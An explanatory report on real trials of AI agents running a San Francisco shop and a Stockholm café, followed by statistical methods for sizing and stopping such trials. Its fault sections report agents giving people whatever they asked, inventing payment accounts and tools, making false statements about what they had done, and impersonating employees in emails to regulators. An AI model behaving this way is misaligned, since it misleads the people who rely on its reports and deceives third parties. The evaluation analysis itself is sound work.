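Luna was much more optimistic. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice from 13 days after the opening, described growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. It had also calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent would take half of that, leaving about $250 a day for stock, wages and model fees.

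By September, Luna had $60,000 of its $100,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, relaying *The New York Times*, had earlier described Luna as "down $62,000" after four months. The two accounts are consistent if $62,000 was the amount left, not the amount lost.

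The true loss may be even more than $40,000. If the account had paid the five months' rent of $37,500, only $2,500 of the $40,000 would be left for fitting out the shop and covering every other shortfall. Andon Labs also employs and pays the staff itself, so it probably bears some costs that don't appear in Luna's balance. A firm that runs a similar trial should charge every cost to the agent's account, including model fees and the time of the people who help it.

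Accounts also differ on how much Luna decides alone. Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). But people signed the lease and helped with permits. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to approve any decision Luna made. According to Slashdot, a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

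### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' other large experiment is a café where people make the coffee and an agent called Mona handles hiring, stock and most other tasks. The café took 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By the time of an early PBS report, sales had passed $5,700, but Mona had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the spending went on setting up the café.

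Mona bought things that the café couldn't use. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes these examples from Andon Labs and adds that the baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that Mona also missed the bakery's ordering deadline several times, so staff had to buy pastries from a supermarket.

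While it ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mona spent about $38,000 and brought in about $9,000, ynet reports. Andon Labs then switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders. Spending might have fallen without the switch, because any café spends heavily when it opens and less once it has its equipment. Andon Labs would have needed a second café that kept the old model to measure how much the switch saved.

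The café's sales also show that a new business's first weeks can be misleading. About half of the $9,000 came in the first two weeks, when an AI-run café was a novelty. By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days Mona's model fees matched or exceeded its sales, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in only $100 to cover the coffee, the rent and the barista.

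These losses don't prove that a person would have done better. New shops and cafés often lose money at first, and some fail because of their location or their idea, whoever runs them. To measure Mona's effect on the results, Andon Labs could compare the café with similar new cafés run by people, or hand this one to a human manager for a few months. Ordering eggs for a kitchen without a stove is easier to judge, since almost any café manager would have avoided it.

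### Faults that recurred

Some faults appeared in several businesses and under different models, so they are unlikely to be quirks of one set-up. The most common was giving people whatever they asked for. Claudius did this with discounts. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for leave, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Anthropic suspects that the cause is training that rewards models for being helpful, and Andon Labs gives a similar explanation. Customers and suppliers are likely to discover this weakness and exploit it repeatedly, which makes limits per customer especially useful.

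Agents also acted on things they had invented. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on Venmo, a payment app. A year later, Luna offered to send an employee an advance on her wages through Venmo, where it had no account. An office agent running on GPT-5 described a nonexistent tool that filled an Amazon basket for a person to approve. When Andon Labs' staff questioned this, the agent gave them the tool's name and inputs. A firm should therefore use the payment system's records to check what an agent has done, and not rely on what the agent reports.

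Luna also forgot an attendance policy it had written and took no formal action against an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' researchers asked it to search its memory for the policy. Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* reports that Luna was by then running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and that people reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. An agent could forget a spending rule in the same way, which is another reason to build limits into the payment software.

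Some of the dishonesty seen in simulations also appeared in real businesses. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna made false statements about what the store had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, although this source is an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Andon Labs' safety report classes most of its agents' false statements as unintentional, but intent may not matter to a regulator who receives an email in someone else's name.

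### Why the trials can't give a failure rate

A single case proves that an agent can make a certain mistake. To estimate how often it will, an organisation has to count both the mistakes and the decisions in which they could have happened. Anthropic's figures imply that Seymour Cash approved at least 800 requests for leniency, but they don't show how many approvals were wrong. A manager with 40 bad approvals out of 800 might be good enough, but one with 400 would not be.

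The number of businesses is also too small. Even if Andon Market and the café were independent tests of the same agent, two failures out of two would be consistent with a success rate as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. In fact, the businesses used different models in different trades and countries, and both changed models partway through.

Human help makes the agents look better than they are. Suppose the kettle shop's agent averages $100 an order over 200 orders, but the manager steps in six times and prevents a loss of about $400 each time. Without her, the agent would have lost about $2,400 more, and its average would have been about $88. A trial of unsupervised decisions should therefore record every rescue as a failure and estimate the loss it prevented.

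The customers probably made the agents' results worse than they would be in normal use. Andon Labs reports that people usually tried several times a day to fool each of its office agents, and it accepts that this may make the tests less realistic. Few office workers would try to buy a truck from a vending machine, for example. However, a business that handles larger sums might attract professional criminals, who would be more persistent than the engineers in these tests.

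The organisers were looking for unknown faults, so it made sense to invite tricks, rescue the agent and change it often. Anthropic called Project Vend a "free-form experiment", and its staff improved the agent whenever they found a fault. Andon Labs wants to learn where agents break down and use that to build better benchmarks. Observer reports that Petersson said the parts that don't work are "fine", because they show how far away full automation is. However, each change to an agent makes the earlier results weaker evidence about the current version.

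None of these trials tested a threshold with consequences either. Alpha Arena ranked the models and had no pass mark. Luna's target was to make a profit while spending less than $100,000, but it had no deadline. The founders didn't expect the shop to be lucrative and plan to keep it open for the full three-year lease. A threshold with consequences might have ended Luna's authority to spend unless the shop averaged $500 a day in sales in the sixth month, with no more than two rescues.

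Slashdot reports that in September 2026 Andon Labs offered outside businesses a preview of Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses. If many businesses used similar agents, someone could start to estimate how often the agents fail. The owners would have to keep each agent unchanged throughout the trial, log every intervention, and report the businesses that closed as well as those that survived.

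## How many decisions must a trial include?

A trial needs about 3,000 decisions without a failure to show that an AI agent fails less than once in 1,000 decisions. Showing that the agent earns nearly as much as a person can take even more decisions. These estimates assume that the decisions are independent, so a trial of a few long runs, or a few weeks of trading in one market, provides much less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would.

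### Rare failures

Suppose the kettle shop's owner worries that the agent will pay a supplier that doesn't exist. If the agent does this with probability p on each order, and the orders are independent, the chance of n orders in a row without such a payment is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the trial has no such payments, the owner can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. The upper bound on p is therefore the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

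Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By statisticians' rule of three, the shop needs about 600 clean orders to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200. It needs about 3,000 to rule out 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000. An agent that grants 40 refunds an hour would make 3,000 decisions in 75 hours. But the shop's purchasing agent places only about 1,000 orders before the shop replaces it, so its own orders could never establish that its failure rate is below about 1 in 330. A decision also counts as clean only after enough time has passed for a failure to appear.

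An authority limit shortens the trial because the owner can accept more frequent failures when each one loses less money. Suppose the owner will accept an average loss of $5 an order from fake suppliers. If each fake supplier could take $10,000, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 2,000, and showing that takes 6,000 orders without a failure. With the $900 limit, the rate only has to be below 1 in 180, which takes 540 orders.

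A rule that allows no failures rejects many good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 orders fails half as often as a standard of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 orders. An agent needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 13,000 to have an 80% chance of passing.

The owner can make the test fairer to good agents by allowing one failure in a longer trial of about 4,750 orders, which gives the same 95% confidence. An agent that fails once in 10,000 orders would pass this trial 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the trial of 3,000. She has to choose the trial length before starting, because switching to the longer trial after a failure would give bad agents a second chance.

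### Average results

Now suppose a chain of kitchenware shops divides its orders at random between an agent and its human buyers to compare their average profit per order. Profit per order has a standard deviation σ of $40. Because the agent costs less to run, the chain will accept an average shortfall of up to δ = $2 an order. With n orders on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n), which is how much the difference would typically vary if the chain repeated the trial.

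The chain wants an agent that truly falls short by the full $2 to pass only 5% of the time. The measured shortfall therefore has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below $2. The chain also wants an agent that truly matches the buyers to pass 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. In 80% of trials, such an agent's measured shortfall is less than 0.842 standard errors. Both conditions hold when $2 equals 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, and solving for n gives

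n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ² / δ²

This comes to about 4,950 orders on each side. The standard error is then 80 cents, and the agent passes if its measured shortfall is less than 68 cents.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the chain's trial | Orders needed on each side |
|---|---|
| None | 4,950 |
| 90% power instead of 80% | 6,850 |
| Standard deviation of $66, as in the kettle shop | 13,500 |
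| Margin of $1 instead of $2 | 19,800 |
| Agent truly earns $1 an order less than the buyers | 19,800 |
| Agent truly earns $20 an order more than the buyers | 40 |

The last two rows drop the assumption that the agent and the buyers are equally good, an assumption *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes as the convention in medical trials. If the kettle shop's agent earns $20 more per order than the present process, about 110 orders on each side would be enough despite the shop's larger spread. But the owner doesn't know this before the trial, and a lucky pilot could mislead her. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) recommends using pilots to estimate how much results vary, but not how large the difference is.

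Medical trials often need far fewer cases because their margins are larger relative to the standard deviation. A trial of two blood-pressure drugs, *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, needed 107 patients per group. Its margin of 5 mm Hg was more than a third of the standard deviation of 13 mm Hg, compared with a twentieth for the chain. The researchers planned to enrol 119 per group in case 10% dropped out. A firm should likewise allow for orders whose results never come in.

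The chain also chose its error rates, 5% for false acceptance and 20% for false rejection. This choice treats a false acceptance as about four times as serious as a false rejection, which is why the statistician Jacob Cohen used these figures, according to Naqvi and colleagues. A firm that could go bankrupt after a false acceptance should use a lower false acceptance rate.

For decisions that are either right or wrong, the spread depends on the success rate. *artbin*, a guide to trial-planning software, gives an example with 90% success in both groups and a margin of five percentage points. With the same error rate and power as the chain's trial, such a trial needs 457 cases per group. An accounts department might expect 99% accuracy and accept a drop of only half a percentage point, which would take about 4,900 invoices per group.

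### Comparing the same cases

The chain can greatly reduce these numbers by having the agent and the buyers judge the same orders, as in shadow mode. If the two sets of results have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ² × (1 − ρ) / δ²

The chain needs about 990 pairs if the correlation is 0.8 and about 2,470 if it is 0.5, compared with 9,900 orders in total when each side handles different ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" and recommends paired comparisons whenever two AI models answer the same questions.

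In the kettle shop, the difference in profit on each order had a standard deviation of $20, so about 620 pairs would be enough to test a $2 margin. The shop could finish that trial before it replaces the agent, although it would have to estimate the profit on the orders it didn't place.

When results are right or wrong, only the cases on which the two sides differ help to separate them. Suppose an agent and a clerk check the same 1,000 invoices. Both are right on 940 and both are wrong on 20. The agent alone is right on 25, and the clerk alone on 15. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend McNemar's test for such results:

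(|25 − 15| − 1)² / (25 + 15) = 2.0

The test statistic is below 3.84, the threshold for a significant difference at the 5% level, so the firm can't say that the agent is better than the clerk. It can still show that the agent is good enough, because the agent scored one percentage point higher and, with one-sided 95% confidence, is at most 0.04 points worse than the clerk, well within a half-point margin.

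### Decisions in the same run

Decisions are independent only if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Within a run, an agent carries its notes, stock and money forward, so one mistake can cause many more. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run in Vending-Bench, the model thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't. Backlund and Petersson report that by message 190 of 1,076 it was searching for emergency contacts. It decided to close the business, then tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account. Its later decisions resulted largely from one misunderstanding, so counting each as a separate failure would be misleading.

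To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of decisions by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions in each run and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same run. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in ten runs of 100, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the trial provides as much information as about 92 independent decisions. If none of the 1,000 decisions failed, the trial would rule out only failure rates above about 3.3%, instead of the 0.3% limit if all 1,000 were independent.

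Longer runs add very little. Ten runs of 1,000 decisions each, with the same correlation, are worth about 99 independent decisions, and ten runs can't be worth more than 100 however long they are. The original 1,000 decisions would be worth about 526 if they were divided into 100 runs of ten. But short runs can miss faults that develop slowly. Backlund and Petersson found that all their models seemed to use their tools much less after about 120 simulated days, so a trial of ten-day runs would have missed the decline. The firm needs many runs, each about as long as the agent will work in practice.

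A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, but a firm should measure its own. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations within groups, such as students in a seminar, fall between 0 and 0.20. The correlation could be much higher for an agent that keeps acting on the same false belief. If it were 1, each run would count as a single decision, however long the run was.

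The five runs per model in Vending-Bench, and the three that Chen and colleagues used, are therefore very small samples. The rule of three is too rough for numbers this small. By the exact calculation, five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%, and three rule out only those above 63%.

Repeating the same task also adds less evidence than it seems to. Mustahsan and colleagues gave agents questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and repeated each question 64 times. Correlations between attempts at the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. GPT-5's correlation was 0.63 on the 26 hardest questions. Its 1,664 answers are therefore equivalent to only about 41 independent ones for estimating how it would do on similar questions. The paper's basic formula for the standard error treats every answer as independent, so here it would give an error about one-sixth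 of the correct size.

On a limited budget, testing new cases is usually better than repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if differences between tasks cause five times as much variance as the agent's own inconsistency, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a 68% smaller standard error than trying ten tasks 40 times each. Repetition also weakens the evidence from the 720 failed attacks on Claude models, which consisted of ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If all 720 attempts are treated as independent, they rule out success rates above about 0.4%, but if attempts at the same scenario nearly always end the same way, they rule out only rates above about 4%.

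Miller found a similar effect in tests of Anthropic's models. In DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error is 50% too small, the evaluation has only a quarter of the information it appears to have.

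### Testing several agents

A firm that tests several agents is more likely to accept a bad one. If ten agents all fall just short of the standard and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of agents, so each of the ten has to pass at 0.5%. The chain would then need about 9,350 orders for each agent instead of 4,950. Holm's method is slightly less strict: it tests the agent with the strongest evidence at 5% divided by ten, the next at 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply Holm's correction to every comparison a firm makes, including those the firm might prefer not to report.

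The chain could instead choose the best agent in a small trial, then test that agent alone on new orders. The second trial needs no correction, as long as the chain ignores the first results when it decides whether the agent passes.

### Trading records

Every trade in a given week depends partly on the same market, so the number of trades is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. Investors usually judge traders by their daily or monthly returns, often using the Sharpe ratio:

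SR = (average return − return on cash) / standard deviation of returns

A trader who earns 0.1% a day more than cash, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. Multiplying by the square root of the 252 trading days in a year gives an annual ratio of about 1.6.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how long a record must be before an investor can be confident that the true ratio exceeds a chosen standard. They call the answer the minimum track record length:

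MinTRL = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + ((γ₄ − 1) / 4) × SR²] × (z / (SR − SR*))²

The result is a number of periods, so a daily Sharpe ratio gives a number of days. SR is the observed ratio and SR* is the threshold it must exceed, such as zero or an index fund's ratio. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The skewness, γ₃, is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. The kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme results are more common.

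For daily returns that follow a bell curve, López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives these lengths at 95% confidence.

| Observed annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed to show it exceeds 0 | Years needed to show it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.83 | Not possible |
| 1 | 2.71 | Not possible |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

A stricter confidence level requires a much longer record. According to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data for 99.9% confidence.

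Large losses also lengthen the record a trial needs. López de Prado describes a fund with two years of monthly returns, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 and some severe losses. If its returns followed a bell curve, an investor could be 98% confident that the true ratio was above zero. With the actual skewness and kurtosis, the confidence drops to 91%. The fund needs a record of 35 months by the formula, instead of about 15.

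The formula uses the observed ratio, so a trial planned with it will be too short. An agent with a true annual ratio of 2 will show less than 2 in about half of all trials, so a firm that stops after 0.69 years will reject this agent about half the time. The trial must last about a year and a half to give the agent an 80% chance of passing. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this neglect of statistical power among five common errors in interpreting the ratio.

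### A two-week contest

Two weeks of cryptocurrency trading, as in the second season of Alpha Arena, provide 14 daily returns. Even if they follow a bell curve, the formula requires a daily Sharpe ratio of at least 0.48 to show that an agent did better than chance, or about 9 a year, since cryptocurrency trades every day. The highest annual ratio among the hedge-fund indices in López de Prado's slides is 2.28. Recording the balance every minute would barely help, because the required annual ratio would still be above 8.

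The winner has to meet a higher standard than this, because the best of several unskilled traders will usually look skilled. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by replacing zero with the ratio that the best of N unskilled traders would be expected to achieve:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the estimated ratio, which is about 1/(number of days − 1). γ is 0.577, e is 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The part in square brackets is 1.30 for six traders, 1.90 for 20 and 3.08 for 545.

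For six agents over 14 days, SR₀ is about 0.36 a day. To beat this figure with 95% confidence, the winner needs a daily Sharpe ratio of about 1.0, which means its average daily gain must roughly equal the standard deviation of its daily returns. A winner that gained 12% over the two weeks, or about 0.8% a day, would pass only if that standard deviation were no more than about 0.8%. Such steady returns seem unlikely in a contest like this, since one account in Alpha Arena's first season lost an average of 9% a day over its last eight days.

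N should include every version the firm tried, even those it rejected before the contest. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials before testing its trading strategies over 139 days. Counting those trials raised SR₀ to 0.26 a day for one strategy, far above the daily ratio of any portfolio in the study. If many versions are nearly identical, counting all of them makes the correction too strict. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of how many were effectively independent.

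### When large losses are missing from the record

All these formulas can fail badly if the worst losses are too rare to appear in the trial. Suppose a trading agent gains an average of 0.1% on ordinary days, with a standard deviation of 0.3%, but loses 60% of its money one day in 500. The rare losses cost an average of 0.12% a day, so the agent loses money overall. Its Sharpe ratio on ordinary days is 0.33, for which the minimum track record length is only 27 days. About 95% of 27-day trials would include none of the 60% losses.

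The corrections for skewness and kurtosis don't solve this problem, because the firm has to estimate both from the same calm record. To rule out a crash rate of 1 in 500 days, the firm would need about 1,500 trading days, or six years, without a crash.

Real returns can make even long records unreliable. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that daily returns have much fatter tails than a bell curve, and that their true kurtosis may not be finite. A firm's estimate of kurtosis could then keep jumping with each new extreme day instead of settling. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) points out that for some models of returns, even the variance is infinite, which leaves the Sharpe ratio undefined.

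The formula for average profit has the same weakness. If one order in 200 goes to a fake supplier and costs the kettle shop $10,000, the true standard deviation is about $708 an order. An owner who used the $66 estimated from ten ordinary purchases would plan for 13,500 orders on each side but need about 1.55 million. The $900 limit on each loss would reduce that to about 26,000, which is still too many for the shop.

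### What stress tests can add

A stress test gives the agent many examples of a rare situation, so the firm doesn't have to wait for them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the kettle shop's orders involves a fake supplier. A trial of 3,000 ordinary orders would include about three. If the shop instead gives the agent 300 independent fake offers and the agent pays none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate for such offers. Because only one order in 1,000 involves a fake supplier, this implies fewer than one such payment per 100,000 orders. Showing the same thing with ordinary orders would take 300,000 of them without a payment to a fake supplier.

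This calculation depends on how often fake offers arrive and how closely the test resembles them. If fraudsters start to target the shop and one order in 20 involves a fake, the same 1% failure rate allows one bad payment in 2,000 orders. If the 300 offers are variations on ten templates, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent tests. Real criminals can also keep changing an offer until the agent accepts it.

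A trading firm can replay prices from past crashes, but the model's training data may include accounts of those crashes. Changing the dates and company names makes this less likely to affect the results, although the price pattern may still be recognisable. The recorded prices also don't react to the agent's orders, so a replay can't show what would happen if the agent tried to sell a large holding when few people were buying.

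A failure in a stress test is stronger evidence than a pass, because a pass is evidence only about the situations the test included. If the agent pays a realistic fake supplier, the shop knows it has a problem, even if it can't yet say how often this would happen.

A full simulation of a business can be repeated many times cheaply. Andon Labs reported $104 in model fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol, so 300 years would cost about $31,000. If none ended in bankruptcy, the shop could conclude that fewer than 1% of years in that simulator would end that way. But all 300 years would share the simulator's errors about customers and suppliers, and more runs wouldn't correct them. A type of fraud that the designers left out would never appear, so the shop would still need the $900 limit for protection.

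## How does a limit on losses change what a trial can prove?

A limit on losses makes a real-money trial affordable, but bad luck can then end the trial before a good agent has proved itself. The limit also distorts the results, because the trial stops just when they look bad. An organisation can allow for both effects if it chooses the limit and the statistical test together, before the agent makes its first decision.

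### Buying information with a loss budget

A loss budget is the total loss an organisation will accept during a trial before stopping it. Suppose the kettle shop tests an agent that pays invoices, and each failure costs $500. The owner will give the agent authority only if the trial shows, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1% of invoices.

If her budget is $500, the first failure ends the trial. By the earlier calculation for rare failures, the agent then needs 299 clean invoices to pass, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 5%. A good agent, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, passes 74% of the time and fails about one trial in four.

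If her budget is $1,000, the trial survives one failure and ends at the second. The agent passes if it has at most one failure in n invoices, so n has to satisfy

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 473, and the good agent now passes 92% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for larger budgets. In every row, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing.

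| Loss budget | Failures the trial survives | Invoices needed | Good agent passes | Average loss from the good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | 299 | 74% | $130 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 473 | 92% | $230 |
| $1,500 | 2 | 628 | 97% | $310 |
| $2,000 | 3 | 773 | 99% | $390 |

A larger budget lowers the chance of rejecting a good agent, but each further $500 lowers it less. Suppose the owner thinks the agent is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 1%. Raising the budget from $500 to $1,000 adds about $300 to the average loss and 9 percentage points to the chance of finding and accepting a good agent. That is worthwhile if a good agent would earn the shop more than about $3,400. Adding another $500 is worthwhile only if a good agent would earn more than about $10,000.

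### When bad luck stops a profitable agent

Results on trades or purchases vary in size, so counting failures isn't enough. Suppose a trading agent gains μ on an average trade, with a standard deviation of σ, and the firm stops the trial when total losses reach B. A short argument gives the chance that bad luck stops a profitable agent.

We can give the agent a score of exp(−θ × total gain), which starts at 1 and rises as the agent loses money. If the gain from each trade follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each trade multiplies the score on average by exp(−θμ + θ²σ²/2), a standard formula in the lecture notes *Brownian motion*. This equals 1 when θ = 2μ/σ², so the average score then stays at 1 throughout the trial.

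An agent that hits the loss limit ends with a score of exp(θB). One that never hits it keeps accumulating gains, so its score falls towards zero. If P is the chance of hitting the limit in an unlimited trial, the average score is P × exp(θB), and this has to equal 1. Therefore

P ≈ exp(−2μB/σ²)

With an average gain of $1, a standard deviation of $40 and a budget of $1,000, the limit stops the profitable agent about 29% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the firm needs a budget of about $2,400. The formula is approximate because the last trade usually takes the loss slightly past the limit, but it works well when the budget is much larger than a typical loss.

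Most of the risk of hitting the $1,000 limit comes early. In a trial of only 1,000 trades, the limit stops this agent about 20% of the time. If the agent gets $1,000 ahead, it can lose $2,000 before it hits the limit, and its chance of ever hitting it falls to 8%.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) studied the harder case of choosing among several options under a loss limit in *The Survival Bandit Problem*. They proved that no strategy is best in every situation. Ordinary learning algorithms experiment freely at first and use what they learn later, but under a loss limit the early experiments may end the trial. A firm testing several agents therefore has a reason to start with the one that did best in simulation.

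### Why a stopped trial misleads

Suppose a trial has at most two decisions, each equally likely to gain or lose $10, so the true average is zero. The firm stops the trial if the first decision loses money. Half of all trials then end with an average of −$10. A quarter have two gains, for an average of $10, and a quarter have a gain and a loss, for an average of zero. Across many trials, the mean of these reported averages is −$2.50 per decision.

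The losing trials end before better luck can offset the first loss, while the winning trials continue and have time to get worse. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for the error:

bias = −(covariance between the average result and the number of decisions) / (average number of decisions)

A loss limit makes the covariance positive because better results lead to longer trials, so the reported average is too low. In the example, the covariance is 3.75 and the average trial has 1.5 decisions, which makes the reported average $2.50 too low.

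The error can be large. Suppose the trading agent truly loses $1 a trade and the trial stops at a loss of $1,000. A classical result cited by Shin and colleagues implies that its record will show an average loss of about $2.60 a trade. An agent that truly gains $1 a trade will show about the same average loss in the trials that the limit stops, because only its unluckiest trials reach the limit. The firm therefore can't tell from the average loss in a stopped trial which of these two agents it has.

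Estimates of failure rates have the same problem. Suppose the shop's $1,000 trial ends with a second failure on invoice 300. Dividing 2 failures by 300 invoices gives 0.67%, but this method tends to give too high a rate because a trial that stops at the second failure always ends on a failure. Leaving out the last invoice gives an unbiased estimate of 1 in 299, or 0.33%.

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, explain that trials stopped because of poor interim results tend to underestimate the treatment's effect, possibly by a lot. Trials that had a rule for stopping on poor results but ran to the end overestimate it somewhat. Stopping because of good results also exaggerates the benefit. Liu and Garrison (2022) studied this effect by simulating a million trials in *Overestimation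 of benefit when clinical trials stop early*.

A flexible budget can also let bad agents pass. Suppose the owner starts with $500 and plans for 299 invoices without a failure. After a failure, she adds $500 and extends the trial to 473 invoices, and after a second failure she extends it to 628. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass each of these trials alone 5% of the time, but with the extensions its overall chance of passing is 9.3%. If she kept extending the trial forever, this agent would be certain to pass eventually.

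### Tests that allow early stopping

A group sequential design solves this by dividing the 5% among a few checks that the firm plans in advance. The shop could pass the agent after 368 invoices if it has had no failures. If it has had one, the trial continues to invoice 497, and the agent passes if it has no more. A second failure at any point ends the trial. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 2.5% chance of passing at each check, or 5% overall. The good agent passes 92% of the time, the same as in the fixed trial of 473 invoices, but 69% of the time it passes after only 368.

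*Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, a guide to cancer trials, says that adding a second analysis brings big gains but that there is little point in planning more than five. It describes a simple rule by the statistician Richard Peto that stops a trial early only if the result would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The final analysis can then use the ordinary 5% significance level.

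The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the firm check after every decision. The shop's owner chooses two failure rates to compare, 1% (the highest she would accept) and 0.1% (what she hopes for). She then keeps a score:

1. She starts the score at 1.
2. After each clean invoice, she multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because a clean invoice is slightly more likely from the better agent.
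3. After each failure, she multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, because a failure is ten times as likely from the worse agent.
4. She gives the agent authority if the score reaches 20.

The table follows one trial in which the agent fails on invoice 150.

| Invoices so far | Failures so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 149 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.5 |
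| 500 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 587 | 1 | 20.1 |

The agent passes on invoice 587. Without the failure, it would have passed on invoice 332.

The score works like a gambler's money. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, each invoice multiplies the score on average by 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1, which is exactly 1 before rounding, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the agent fails more than 1% of the time, its odds are worse. The chance of false acceptance is therefore at most 5%, however often the owner checks and whatever her reason for stopping. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a general theory of testing based on such games.

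In Wald's full test, the firm also rejects the agent if its score falls to a set lower limit. The shop's trial uses the loss budget instead of that limit. The table compares the three designs with a budget of $1,000.

| Design | Invoices needed with no failures | Invoices needed with one failure | Good agent passes | Can the owner add money after a second failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 473 | 473 | 92% | No |
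| Two planned checks | 368 | 497 | 92% | No |
| Sequential test | 332 | 587 | 90% | Yes |

The sequential test gives up only two percentage points, and the owner can extend the trial without raising the chance of false acceptance above 5%, but she can't know in advance how long the trial will take. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that stopping points may differ between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce.

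A confidence sequence is a confidence interval that stays valid no matter when the firm stops the trial. To build one, the owner keeps a separate score against every possible failure rate, not only 1%, and rejects each rate whose score reaches 20. The upper limit on the failure rate is 1.6% after 200 clean invoices, 1% after 332, and 0.4% after 1,000. These limits are slightly higher than those from the rule of three, which is valid only for a trial whose length is fixed in advance.

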